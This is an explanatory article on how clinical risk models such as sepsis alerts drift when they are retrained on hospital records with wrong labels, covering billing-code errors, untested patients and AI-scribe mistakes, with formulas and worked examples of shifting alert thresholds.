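# Learning drift in clinical decision-support models retrained on mislabelled hospital records, and the safeguards that catch it

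## How clinical decision-support models are deployed and retrained

A clinical decision-support model is a computer program that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate a risk or recommend an action for clinicians to weigh. Typical models estimate the chance that an inpatient will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), need intensive care, or be readmitted soon after going home. Developers build such a model by fitting it to the records of past patients, which supply a label for each patient, meaning the outcome or diagnosis that the model has to predict. Some developers later retrain the model on newer records because patients and medical practice change. Learning drift is a gradual change in a model's outputs caused by what it learns in retraining rather than by a change in the patients. It becomes a safety problem when the newer labels are wrong, because each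 retraining can then move the recommendations a little further from what patients need.

Clinical decision-support models are common in US hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 acute care hospitals, weighted to represent the country, and found that 69% used predictive models of some kind. On a separate question, 70% reported predicting inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and 41% reported using AI to recommend treatments. Among the hospitals with predictive models, 74% used some from the company that supplies their electronic health record, 68% used some from another outside developer and 55% had built some themselves. The people who retrain a model may therefore work for a different organisation from the people who write the records.

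### From patient record to alert

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how CHARTwatch, a warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, went through each of the usual steps. The system warns staff that a patient is likely to die in hospital or need intensive care. It covers the general medicine ward, which has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year.

The team started with admissions between April 2011 and December 2019. They took each patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs, and divided every stay into six-hour windows. Each window became a row of features (the model's inputs), such as average blood pressure. Because the training records contained entry errors, with the highest body temperature listed as 6,932 °C, the team trimmed every measurement at its 1st and 99th percentiles. They filled gaps with the patient's last recorded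 value or, if there was none, with an average. They also added features for whether staff had taken a measurement and how long ago, which can be informative because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them.

For training, four events counted as deterioration: death on the ward, or transfer to intensive care, to a four-bed unit for sicker patients, or to palliative care. Staff decide on the three kinds of transfer, so two equally sick patients can end up with different labels if intensive care has a free bed for only one of them. Trimming at percentiles does not correct errors in these labels, because a mistaken "yes" in the outcome column has the same form as a correct one.

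The fitted model has two stages. The first scores each window using curves built from straight pieces, so that risk can rise steeply across one range of a blood result and stay flat across another. The second is a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning inputs into a probability, which combines the current score with its change since the previous window and since the start of the stay. The team also tried neural networks but chose the simpler design because it performed about as well and ran quickly.

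The model outputs a probability, so someone has to set the alert threshold, the predicted risk above which the model issues an alert or recommendation. Clinicians at St. Michael's wanted few false alarms and suggested two false alerts for each true one. The team picked a slightly stricter threshold, at which 40% of alerted patients in the validation data had gone on to deteriorate, or 1.5 false alerts for each true one.

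Validation means testing a model on patients whose data were not used to fit it. Pou-Prom and colleagues split their data by date, fitting the model to earlier patients and testing it on later ones, as happens in real use. In November 2019 they began a silent trial, in which the model ran on current patients but clinicians did not see its output. The trial revealed problems that old data could not have shown. The laboratory switched to a new test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, so the team had to rescale the values. Database connections for medications and nurses' notes proved unreliable, and the team dropped both sources without loss of performance. A silent trial can test accuracy, speed and reliability on incoming cases, but it cannot show whether clinicians who see the output make different decisions or whether patients do better. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) make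 this point about laboratory software in *High Time for Pathology AI*.

The pandemic extended the planned four-month silent testing period by six months. In August 2020, two of the ward's seven physician teams began to receive alerts, and by 20 October the whole system was live. A script now scores every patient on the ward each hour and sends "High risk" alerts to the phones of doctors and the charge nurse. Over the first 19 months, it sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day on a service with about 84 patients at a time.

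### What the performance figures measure

Most of the figures that developers report come from a table of counts like this one, with invented numbers for 1,000 patients.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| No alert | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Clinicians who receive the alerts also care about the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, here 60 of 150, or 40%.

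All of these figures change with the threshold, even when the model stays the same. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold and the model now flags 75 of the patients who deteriorate and 225 of those who do not. Sensitivity rises to 75%, the FPR rises to 25%, and the positive predictive value falls to 25%.

The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. If 100 patients have the outcome and 900 do not, there are 90,000 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

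AUC and the positive predictive value of alerts can move in opposite directions, as they did in Toronto. For the four-event outcome, the AUC rose from 0.735 in the silent trial to 0.768 in live use, while the positive predictive value fell from 31% to 27%. For death or intensive care alone, the AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.759, while the positive predictive value rose from 17% to 26%. All four positive predictive values were below the 40% that the team had set the alert threshold to achieve.

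A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. Among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 deteriorate. The AUC cannot detect a loss of calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every predicted risk halves, the AUC stays the same, but a patient who used to score 20% now scores 10% and no longer crosses a threshold of 15%. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which the ranking of patients held steady while the predicted risks diverged from the actual rates. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found calibration assessments for only 32%.

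Every figure in this group is also calculated as if the label were correct. If a patient deteriorated and nobody recorded it, a correct alert for that patient counts as a false one.

### Reasons and schemes for retraining

The usual reason to retrain is data drift, a change over time in the patients or measurements that a model receives. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes how EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of heart surgery, quickly went out of date because surgical results improved so fast. Its replacement came about 13 years after the original. Sometimes the change is abrupt. According to Guan and colleagues, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020 after a change in its patients caused false alerts.

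Guan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. The patients' features may change, for instance when a model fitted to elderly patients is used on younger ones. The outcome may become more common, as in an outbreak. Statisticians call this "label shift", a confusing name because every label may be correct. Finally, the link between features and outcome may change, for instance when a new guideline would lead to a different diagnosis for the same patient.

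The simplest option is to leave the model fixed. A fixed model cannot undergo learning drift, but it also cannot adapt to data drift. Most approved medical devices with AI are "locked" in this way, according to the 2026 review *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. A locked model does not change as hospitals use it, though the developer can still issue a new version. Recalibration is a small update that rescales the predicted risks and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Guan and colleagues describe one comparison of five updating strategies in which simple recalibration often did as well as more complex methods.

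Full retraining means fitting the model again, either on all the data so far or on a sliding window of recent records, such as the latest two years. Jenkins and colleagues say researchers currently choose between these arbitrarily, and doubt that either is optimal. A model fitted to a long history adapts slowly to change. If the rate of an outcome climbs steadily from 8% to 12% over five years, a model fitted to all five years is calibrated to the average rate of roughly 10%, while today's patients face 12%.

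The choice of training window also determines how much harm a batch of bad labels can do. Suppose a hospital has ten years of records and adds 10,000 a year. If the model is refitted on all of them, the newest year makes up a tenth of the data, so a bad year shifts the model only slightly but stays in the training set permanently. With a two-year window, the newest year makes up half the data, so a bad year can shift the model a lot before it leaves the window two years later. By then, the model's alerts may have influenced the labels in the records that replace it.

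Continuous updating adjusts the model as each new patient's data arrive, rather than in separate rounds of retraining. Developers can set how quickly old records lose weight. If each year's records count for 0.8 of the weight of the following year's, a five-year-old record carries about a third of the weight of a new one. This suits a hospital that changes quickly, but it makes the model hard to test. Jenkins and colleagues point out that when the model changes with every patient, only the next patient is available to validate each version. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, add that the same inputs can produce different outputs from one month to the next, and that doctors may struggle to know how far to trust a tool that keeps changing.

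Models are more commonly updated in separate versions. Retraining produces a candidate, which the hospital or vendor compares with the current model before deciding whether to replace it. Retraining may follow a schedule; QRISK, a British cardiovascular risk score, has had yearly updates. Elsewhere, user complaints have long prompted updates. In *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) would rely on complaints only as a last resort. They would rather have teams plan for known changes, such as a software upgrade, and let routine monitoring trigger updates. They acknowledge that monitoring can also trigger an update for a drop in performance that is statistically significant but clinically trivial.

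How often deployed models are updated is poorly documented. Saelmans and colleagues reviewed 56 models, from papers published between 2010 and the start of 2024, and found that only seven (13%) had been updated after they went into use. Four of the updates were recalibrations, two removed inputs, and the review gives no method for the seventh. None is described as a full refit on new labels. The count probably misses many updates, because hospitals have little reason to publish a paper when they retrain a model, and vendors have even less. There is also little guidance on retraining. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining, whereas finance and retail treat it as routine.

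### Data drift and learning drift

In principle, a hospital can separate the two kinds of drift with a simple experiment. It first runs the current model and the retrained candidate on the same set of old patient records, so any difference in the outputs comes from retraining. It then runs one fixed model on last year's patients and on this year's, so any difference comes from the patients or the way the hospital measures them.

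The experiment does not show whether a change is an improvement. Retraining should alter the outputs when patients have really changed, so a candidate model that gives higher sepsis risks than its predecessor may be right. But it may instead have learned from a year in which staff merely recorded sepsis more readily. The two cases can look the same in the training data, with more positive labels among similar patients, so distinguishing them requires evidence from outside those labels.

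"Learning drift" is not a standard term. Guan and colleagues describe data drift, model drift and calibration drift, and treat feedback loops, in which a model's outputs affect the data that later train it, as a further hazard. The CHARTwatch team worried about such a loop in their own system. Because staff act on an alert to prevent the bad outcome, retraining on the resulting records could make the model worse. Other researchers have studied parts of the problem under narrower names. Error amplification is the cycle in which a model's mistakes become labels and the next retraining reinforces them. Contamination bias is the distortion from retraining on outcomes that the model's own alerts helped to prevent. Statisticians who study the approval of updates use "bio-creep" to mean a gradual loss of performance over a series of updates that each passed approval.

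## How hospital records come to carry wrong labels

A label error is a label that differs from what was true of the patient. Hospitals make such errors in two directions, each with its own rate. Let y be the patient's true outcome (1 for a case, 0 for a non-case) and ỹ the recorded label. The rates are:

- ρ1 = P(ỹ = 0 | y = 1), the share of true cases recorded as negative
- ρ0 = P(ỹ = 1 | y = 0), the share of non-cases recorded as positive

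Label error is random if ρ1 and ρ0 are each the same for all patients, and systematic if either rate varies with patients' features. The two rates can differ from each other even when the error is random. For example, a hospital that misses half of its sepsis cases and never records a false one has random label error if it misses the same share of cases among young and old patients, and among mildly and gravely ill ones. If it mostly misses cases among the mildly ill, the error is systematic, and a model can learn it as though it were a fact about mild illness.

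To measure these rates, researchers need a more reliable judgement than the recorded label, so they usually ask clinicians to read the whole chart and decide whether the patient had the condition. They then compare that decision with the label. Such studies report 1 − ρ1 as the label's sensitivity and 1 − ρ0 as its specificity.

### Billing codes used as diagnoses

Many labels begin as billing codes. When a patient goes home, the hospital translates the diagnoses into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In some countries, including Germany and the United States, the hospital's payment depends on these codes. Developers like using them because they are available for every stay. But the codes reflect what staff documented and what the payment rules allow, which can differ from what the patient had.

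Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, compared codes with chart review for 10,334 stays in ten German hospitals between 2015 and 2017. Severe sepsis, meaning sepsis with organ failure, occurred in 3.3% of admissions according to the charts and 1.4% according to the codes. Only 34.4% of the true cases carried the code (95% confidence interval 21.6% to 49.9%), so ρ1 was about 0.66. Specificity was 99.8%, so ρ0 was about 0.002. Because non-cases vastly outnumber cases, even a ρ0 that low meant that about a sixth of the patients with the code did not have severe sepsis.

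Cases without the code tended to be milder. Of the patients with the code, 41.9% died in hospital, compared with 27.8% of all patients whose charts showed severe sepsis.

Results elsewhere vary widely. *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis*, a systematic review of 12 studies, covers 38 ways of identifying sepsis from codes. Sensitivity ranged from 5.9% to 82.3%, and the median positive predictive value was 50%.

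US hospitals earn more for an admission with recorded complications, which can lead to false positives in the codes. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025, including the code for anaemia after heavy bleeding, which in maternity care usually follows childbirth. In hospitals where use of the code grew by at least 30%, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions, while transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. The transfusion figures are weak evidence on their own, since many anaemic patients do not need a transfusion. The other hospitals already used the code for 7.9% of maternity admissions at the start of the period, so part of the rise may be the first group catching up with them.

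An audit gives more direct evidence. At one hospital system, the code rose from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years, and an insurer's reviewers found that fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria. If that held for every coded admission, ρ0 would be about 0.19 or higher. The insurer chose this system because its coding had grown unusually fast, so the figure is weak evidence about hospitals in general.

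Hospitals dispute the insurers' interpretation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the rise in severe codes to older and sicker patients and to changes in coding rules. Ageing cannot easily explain a jump in one maternity code at only some hospitals, but both sides have money at stake. Wennberg and colleagues point out that the rise coincided with the spread of AI coding tools, but they did not test whether the hospitals with the largest rises were using them.

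Insurers make the same complaint about sepsis. PYMNTS's *AI Deployed by Both Hospitals and Insurers in Payment War* reports that the chief executive of the insurer Centene told investors that in some places people who arrive at the emergency department with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis". No chart review backs the remark, but the error it describes runs in the opposite direction from the German one, so a developer cannot assume that sepsis codes are wrong in the same direction everywhere.

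### Competing definitions and changes of code

Some labels don't match the patient because doctors disagree about how to define the condition. Under an older definition, sepsis-1, a patient has sepsis if an infection comes with general signs of inflammation, such as a fast pulse or a raised white cell count. The current definition, sepsis-3, requires life-threatening organ dysfunction. When Schwarzkopf and colleagues applied both definitions to the same charts, 6.5% of admissions met sepsis-1 and 2.9% met sepsis-3. A patient with pneumonia, a fever and a fast pulse but no organ dysfunction can therefore have sepsis under the older definition but not the current one, even if nobody misreads the chart.

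Researchers must then decide which codes stand for the definition. *Differences in reported sepsis incidence according to study design* covers studies that used anywhere from 1 to more than 1,200 codes. Choosing codes to reduce one kind of error increases the other, as in the German data on three ways of finding severe sepsis. The German study reports ρ0 directly for the first way, and the other two values can be calculated from its other figures.

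| Codes that count as severe sepsis | ρ1 | ρ0 | Coded patients without severe sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific code for severe sepsis or septic shock | 0.66 | 0.002 | 17% |
| Any sepsis code plus any organ failure code | 0.60 | 0.005 | 26% |
| Any infection code plus any organ failure code | 0.27 | 0.05 | 65% |

The broadest rule finds most of the true cases, but nearly two thirds of its positives are false. These false positives are patients with an infection and an organ problem that may be unrelated, such as an elderly person with long-standing kidney disease and a urinary infection.

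The meaning of a label can also change on a particular date. German sepsis coding followed the sepsis-1 criteria until 2019, so a training set that spans that year can mix two definitions in one column. US hospitals made a larger change in 2015, when they replaced ICD-9 with ICD-10. The American Council on Science and Health recounts an investigation by the news site STAT and researchers at MIT in which a sepsis model's AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.60 over the years studied. A version retrained without any ICD codes ended with an AUC 0.15 higher. Some of the decline occurred because the hospital had also absorbed other facilities with different patients.

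The codes in that investigation were inputs to the model, so its figures do not measure label error. But the same switch can corrupt labels that are derived from codes. Suppose one old code splits into five new ones and the developer's updated list includes only four. From the day of the switch, every patient with the fifth code is labelled negative, and ρ1 rises for that subtype alone. A list that is too broad raises ρ0 instead.

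### Patients nobody tested

Some conditions enter the record only if a clinician orders a test. Developers commonly treat untested patients as not having the condition. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that many sepsis models rely on this assumption because their definition of sepsis depends on laboratory results. Training only on tested patients would avoid it, but the resulting model might apply only to the small fraction of patients who get the test.

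Let t be 1 if a clinician tested the patient and 0 if not. With a perfectly accurate test, the recorded label is ỹ = y × t. A non-case is always recorded correctly, so ρ0 is zero. A case is missed exactly when the patient isn't tested, so ρ1 for patients with features x is P(t = 0 | y = 1, x). Every error is therefore a missed case, and the error rate is highest among the cases that clinicians are least likely to test.

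Chang and colleagues distinguish disparate censorship from undertesting. Disparate censorship means that clinicians test one group of patients at a different rate from another. Undertesting means that they test one group less than another at the same level of risk. A group with less disease may reasonably get fewer tests, which is disparate censorship without undertesting. Equal testing rates can also hide undertesting, if one group is sicker and should be getting more tests.

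Chang and colleagues simulated patients with ten features and a known true outcome to see when undertesting harms one group more than another. They trained a model on the recorded labels and evaluated it on the true outcomes. When they raised the threshold for testing in the higher-risk group, the gap in AUC between the groups widened as more cases went unrecorded. When they raised it in the lower-risk group instead, the gap never exceeded 0.01, because that group had few cases to miss. In theory, there would be no gap if the groups had the same features and the same relation between features and disease. Even then, a model could underestimate the risk in both groups while ranking patients equally well in each.

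Gaps also appeared when the disease followed a different pattern in each group. For instance, women with heart attacks may have different symptoms from men. If doctors order tests based on typical male symptoms, they can miss women at high risk as well as women at low risk, and the recorded labels then rank women's risk incorrectly.

Chang and colleagues also looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a research database of real records from a Boston hospital. The data covered 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to get several common tests, including blood counts, chest X-rays and blood cultures, which form part of some definitions of sepsis. This establishes disparate censorship but does not prove that Black patients were undertested, because the comparison did not match patients by risk.

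Later work supports the assumption that testing is selective. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) examined which patients in 78,475 emergency visits had test results three hours after arrival. Sicker patients were more likely to have them, and availability differed by race. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) uses the formula ỹ = y × t and proposes a way to learn from such labels instead of following the default of training on ỹ as if it were y.

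### Copied notes and AI-written notes

Codes and chart reviews both depend on what the notes contain. Clinicians often copy text from earlier notes, which can keep a diagnosis in the chart after another doctor has ruled it out. Any resulting labelling error is likely to be a false positive. Patients with long stays or many visits are most at risk because they have more old text to copy.

Few studies have measured this effect on labels. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) added redundant text to the records of 300 real admissions and had language models summarise each stay. Passages copied from human notes had little effect on the summaries, even when they made up half of the record. Adding AI-written summaries of the same length made the models' summaries modestly worse. The scores measure the quality of summaries, so copied text could still contain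 wrong diagnoses.

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to correct and sign. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors who had volunteered to use one checked 356 of their own draft notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 18% left out something the doctor would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another gave a history of osteoporosis without evidence. The doctors rated 5.3% of the drafts as containing an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

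A draft error becomes a label error only if the doctor reviewing the note leaves it in. In the same pilot, doctors changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data, and the median note had 9% of its words changed. Taylor and colleagues did not report how many of the unchanged notes contained errors.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations, many of them played by actors, through three commercial scribes. AI reviewers then tried to refute each suspected error. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that the reviewers did not refute. The figure was 24.8% after excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to the hospital's records might avoid. On a sample of the notes, the rate ranged from 28% to 97% depending on how strict the reviewers' instructions were. Two clinicians checked separate samples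 of the published errors and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12.

Several of these errors would directly affect labels. In 22 of its 141 consultations, one product omitted a diagnosis that the doctor had stated aloud, which would raise ρ1. Other notes described planned tests as already done, so an untested patient would appear to have been tested. These notes were unsigned drafts, and a careful doctor would presumably catch some of the errors.

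Missing context also causes omissions. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) examined AI drafts for 3,000 US primary care visits. Of the facts missing from the drafts, 32.9% were details, such as doses, that were in the patient's existing record but not mentioned in the conversation. Patients with long histories are presumably most at risk, because more of their information goes unmentioned during a visit.

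When a patient needs an interpreter, AI scribes can also copy the interpreter's errors into the record. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a study of simulated consultations, two scribes carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into the note. For errors in translating the patient's own words, the counts were 8 and 10 out of 10. The sample is very small, but omissions were the most common interpreter error, and an omitted symptom makes a missed diagnosis more likely.

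Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that AI scribes also enter wrong drug names and diagnoses in NHS records during routine care (Stanciuc, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, 2026). According to the report, 27 such products were in use.

AI scribes may also correct old errors. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a study at Texas Oncology in which the number of documented diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with a scribe. They argue that such increases often come from conditions that busy doctors used to leave out, in which case ρ1 falls. If some of the extra diagnoses are wrong, ρ0 also rises, and a count of diagnoses cannot separate the two effects. Either way, the recorded rate of a condition can jump in the year a hospital adopts the software, even if its patients have not changed.

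### Labels extracted from text

When no code fits the outcome, developers can extract a label from the notes with a keyword search or a language model. A search for "pneumonia" may count "no sign of pneumonia" as a case, and may miss cases in which the doctor abbreviated the word. Language models handle negation better but can still misjudge how much doubt a doctor is expressing. Liu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who, only because the patient keeps asking, writes that a cancer is unlikely to return. A model may misinterpret this as a sign that the doctor is seriously considering a recurrence.

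The researchers used one language model to insert an unconfirmed diagnosis into an existing note, always a condition absent from the patient's record. A second model then summarised the stay. The inserted diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it was not, but the difference was not statistically significant. With other summarising models, the rate for related diagnoses ranged from 5.8% to 31.2%. Standard quality scores did not detect the problem.

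The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% stated it as confirmed. The effect on labels therefore depends on how the extraction program treats doubtful diagnoses. If it counts "possible sepsis" as sepsis, ρ0 rises. If it does not, most of these insertions do no harm, but true cases that the doctor described cautiously become false negatives. One weakness of the experiment is that a clinician who reviewed 24 of the insertions considered only 14 unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 reached the summary.

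Developers often check extracted labels against billing codes, which are also error-prone. *LearnActCoder* (2026) used a language model to sort 1,028 mismatches between an automated coding system and the recorded codes. In 24.9% of them, the discharge summary appeared not to support the recorded code. The supporting evidence may have been elsewhere in the chart, or the hospital's code may have been wrong.

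### Why most of these errors are systematic

Typing errors can affect any patient's record, so the wrong labels they produce are close to random. The other causes of wrong labels depend on how ill patients are, who treats them, when they come to hospital or how they communicate. A typical model uses most of these factors, or something closely related to them, as features.

Label errors in the German sepsis data were not random. Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, examined which of the 1,310 severe sepsis cases from the same chart review the hospitals had failed to record. Hospitals assigned the severe sepsis code to 56.2% of cases when someone had written the word "sepsis" in the chart, compared with 5.5% when no one had.

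Whether doctors wrote "sepsis" in the record depended on the patient's condition. A simple decision tree, using facts such as the number of failing organs and whether the infection was pneumonia, separated the cases that doctors named from those they did not with an AUC of 0.78. If the omissions had been random, the AUC would have been about 0.5. Doctors were more likely to name sepsis in patients with four or more failing organs and less likely to name it in patients with pneumonia, perhaps because they recorded only the pneumonia.

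The codes showed the same pattern. Patients with a code averaged 4.0 failing organs, against 2.6 for those without one. Schwarzkopf and colleagues' figures give a ρ1 of 0.75 for patients treated outside intensive care, which implies about 0.61 for those treated in it. A model trained on these codes would learn to underestimate how common sepsis is on ordinary wards, where an early warning is most useful.

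Coding varied even more by hospital than by ward. The share of true sepsis cases given a sepsis code ranged from 10.7% at one hospital to 58.5% at another, so a model trained on pooled records could treat differences in coding as differences in risk.

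## How wrong labels shift a retrained model's recommendations

Given enough records, a well-fitted risk model estimates how often patients with certain features are labelled positive, which may differ from how often they have the outcome. If staff miss some cases, the model's risk estimates are too low, by an amount that depends on the rates of missed cases (ρ1) and false positives (ρ0).

### The risk a model learns

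Take all patients who share the same features, and let p be their true risk. Some of them are true cases whom staff record correctly, and these make up a share (1 − ρ1) × p of the group. Others are non-cases whom staff record as cases, a share ρ0 × (1 − p). The learned risk is the sum of the two shares, which simplifies to:

learned risk = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) × true risk + ρ0

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general version in which both error rates can differ from patient to patient.

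The final ρ0 is the lowest possible learned risk. Even patients who cannot have the condition get this score, because that share of them carry a false positive label. The factor in front of the true risk narrows the range of scores, so the highest possible learned risk is 1 − ρ1. When both kinds of error occur, the model underestimates high risks and overestimates low ones. The broadest of the German rules for finding severe sepsis from codes had a ρ1 of 0.27 and a ρ0 of 0.05. If those errors were random, a patient with a true risk of 40% would score 32%, and one with a true risk of 5% would score 8%.

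Random errors don't change the ranking of patients as long as ρ0 and ρ1 add up to less than 1. The factor is then positive, so a patient with a higher true risk also has a higher learned risk, and the AUC against the true outcomes stays the same. If the two rates added up to exactly 1, the labels would carry no information about the patients, and if they added up to more than 1, the ranking would reverse.

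The alert threshold, however, stays where it was while the scores move. Solving the formula for the true risk gives the point at which alerts now begin:

true risk needed for an alert = (alert threshold − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

Missed cases in the training labels raise the true risk at which a retrained model starts to alert, and false positives lower it. Menon and colleagues show that when the two error rates are equal, 0.5 is the only threshold that still corresponds to the same true risk. Alerts for uncommon outcomes usually need a much lower threshold. With a threshold of 0.20 and both error rates at 10%, alerts would begin at a true risk of 12.5% rather than 20%.

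A real model follows the formula only approximately. Missed cases leave it with fewer positive examples, so its estimates are less precise. Its design may also be too rigid. In a logistic regression, for instance, the predicted risk keeps rising towards 1, so the model cannot exactly fit a curve that levels off at 0.7.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital trained its model on 10,000 correctly labelled records, including 1,000 true cases, and set the alert threshold at 0.20. Staff then start recording a random 30% of true cases as negative, though they never record a false positive. The patient mix stays the same, with a true prevalence of 10%. Each update adds 2,000 records, in which 140 of the 200 true cases are labelled positive.

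The hospital refits the model on all its records at each update, so the correct labels dilute the wrong ones. After three updates, 6,000 of the 16,000 records come from faulty batches, and the overall ρ1 is 0.30 × 6,000/16,000, or about 0.11. The table shows results for one patient whose true risk is 0.22.

| Training data | Share from faulty batches | Patient's score | Alert? | True risk needed for an alert |
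|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 10,000 records | 0% | 0.220 | Yes | 0.200 |
| After 1 update | 17% | 0.209 | Yes | 0.211 |
| After 2 updates | 29% | 0.201 | Yes | 0.219 |
| After 3 updates | 38% | 0.195 | No | 0.225 |
| After 10 updates | 67% | 0.176 | No | 0.250 |
| Sliding window, new records only | 100% | 0.154 | No | 0.286 |

The patient stops triggering an alert at the third update, although no single update lowers the score by more than 0.011. The drops get smaller as the training set grows, but the score keeps falling towards 0.154. If the model is retrained on a sliding window of records, the score reaches 0.154 as soon as the last original record drops out. From then on, nobody with a true risk between 0.20 and 0.286 triggers an alert.

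Correcting the recording practice does not immediately restore the alert. Suppose the hospital labels every batch correctly after the third update but leaves the old records unchanged. The fourth update raises the score to 0.198, which is still too low to trigger the alert. The fifth raises it to 0.2002, and the alert returns.

Even recalibration, the mildest kind of update, doesn't protect against wrong labels. Suppose the hospital kept its original model and rescaled the risks to match the first faulty batch, which recorded a rate of 7% where the model predicted 10%. This could cut the patient's score to about 0.15 in a single step. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that recalibrating a model to agree with faulty labels can worsen its calibration against the true ones.

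False positives cause the opposite problem. If staff missed no cases but recorded 5% of non-cases as positive, a model fitted only to the new records would give a patient with a true risk of 0.16 a score of 0.202, and that patient would now trigger an alert.

### Experiments with random errors

Researchers measure these effects by taking a clinical dataset, treating its labels as correct and corrupting a known share of them. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues did this with five datasets in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025), randomly changing 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative. The table gives the share of patients whom a logistic regression then misclassified, judged by the original labels.

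| Dataset | 5% of cases missed | 20% missed | 40% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, eICU database | 24.4% | 27.1% | 41.0% |
| Shock, MIMIC database | 20.8% | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Lung cancer | 31.7% | 33.7% | 43.0% |
| Mortality | 19.5% | 23.2% | 33.2% |
| SUPPORT, a dataset of seriously ill patients | 33.1% | 36.7% | 44.2% |

In every dataset, the damage grows much more between 20% and 40% than between 5% and 20%. The formula helps explain why. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, a model classifies a patient as a case only if the true risk exceeds 0.5/(1 − ρ1). That limit is 53% when staff miss 5% of cases, 63% when they miss 20% and 83% when they miss 40%. About half of the patients in these datasets were cases, so many of them had a true risk below 83%.

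The same experiment suggests that the faulty labels left the ranking of patients largely intact. Nagaraj and colleagues also fitted models with a method that compensates for a known rate of labelling errors. On the eICU data with 40% of cases missed, it reduced the model's error from 41.0% to 24.3%. In all five datasets, the compensated model did almost as well with 40% of cases missed as with 5%, with a difference of at most one percentage point. The method could not have recovered so much accuracy if the faulty labels had destroyed the information about who was sicker. But it needs the true rate of labelling errors, which the researchers knew because they had set it themselves.

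Without that compensation, many wrong predictions looked correct because they agreed with the corrupted labels. In the lung cancer data with 40% of cases missed, these made up 23.4% of the predictions.

Errors that arise naturally can do much less damage. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* (Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of 37,651 pregnancies at a Dublin maternity hospital with the diabetes team's list of laboratory-confirmed cases of gestational diabetes. The records missed 14.3% of the cases and wrongly labelled 2.3% of the non-cases. Yet a model trained on the raw labels had an AUC of 0.817, the same as one trained on validated labels. For three other types of model, the difference in AUC was at most 0.004.

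Calibration also worsened very little. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, with a prevalence of 11% according to the records and 10.5% according to the diabetes team. If the errors were random, a woman with a true risk of 0.22 would score 0.206. The comparison is weaker because the validated data, including the test set, left out every pregnancy on which the two sources disagreed, so the models were never tested on the women whose records were wrong.

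Germaine and colleagues then added random errors to the validated training labels, at rates from 0% to 90%. The AUC declined gradually, and false positives did more harm than missed cases, partly because the same error rate produces more of them. Among 1,000 of these women, about 117 had the condition and 883 did not, so a 10% error rate produces about 12 missed cases or 88 false positives. The researchers also cite an earlier study of medical images in which the average AUC fell only from 0.803 to 0.776 as the error rate rose from 10% to 40%.

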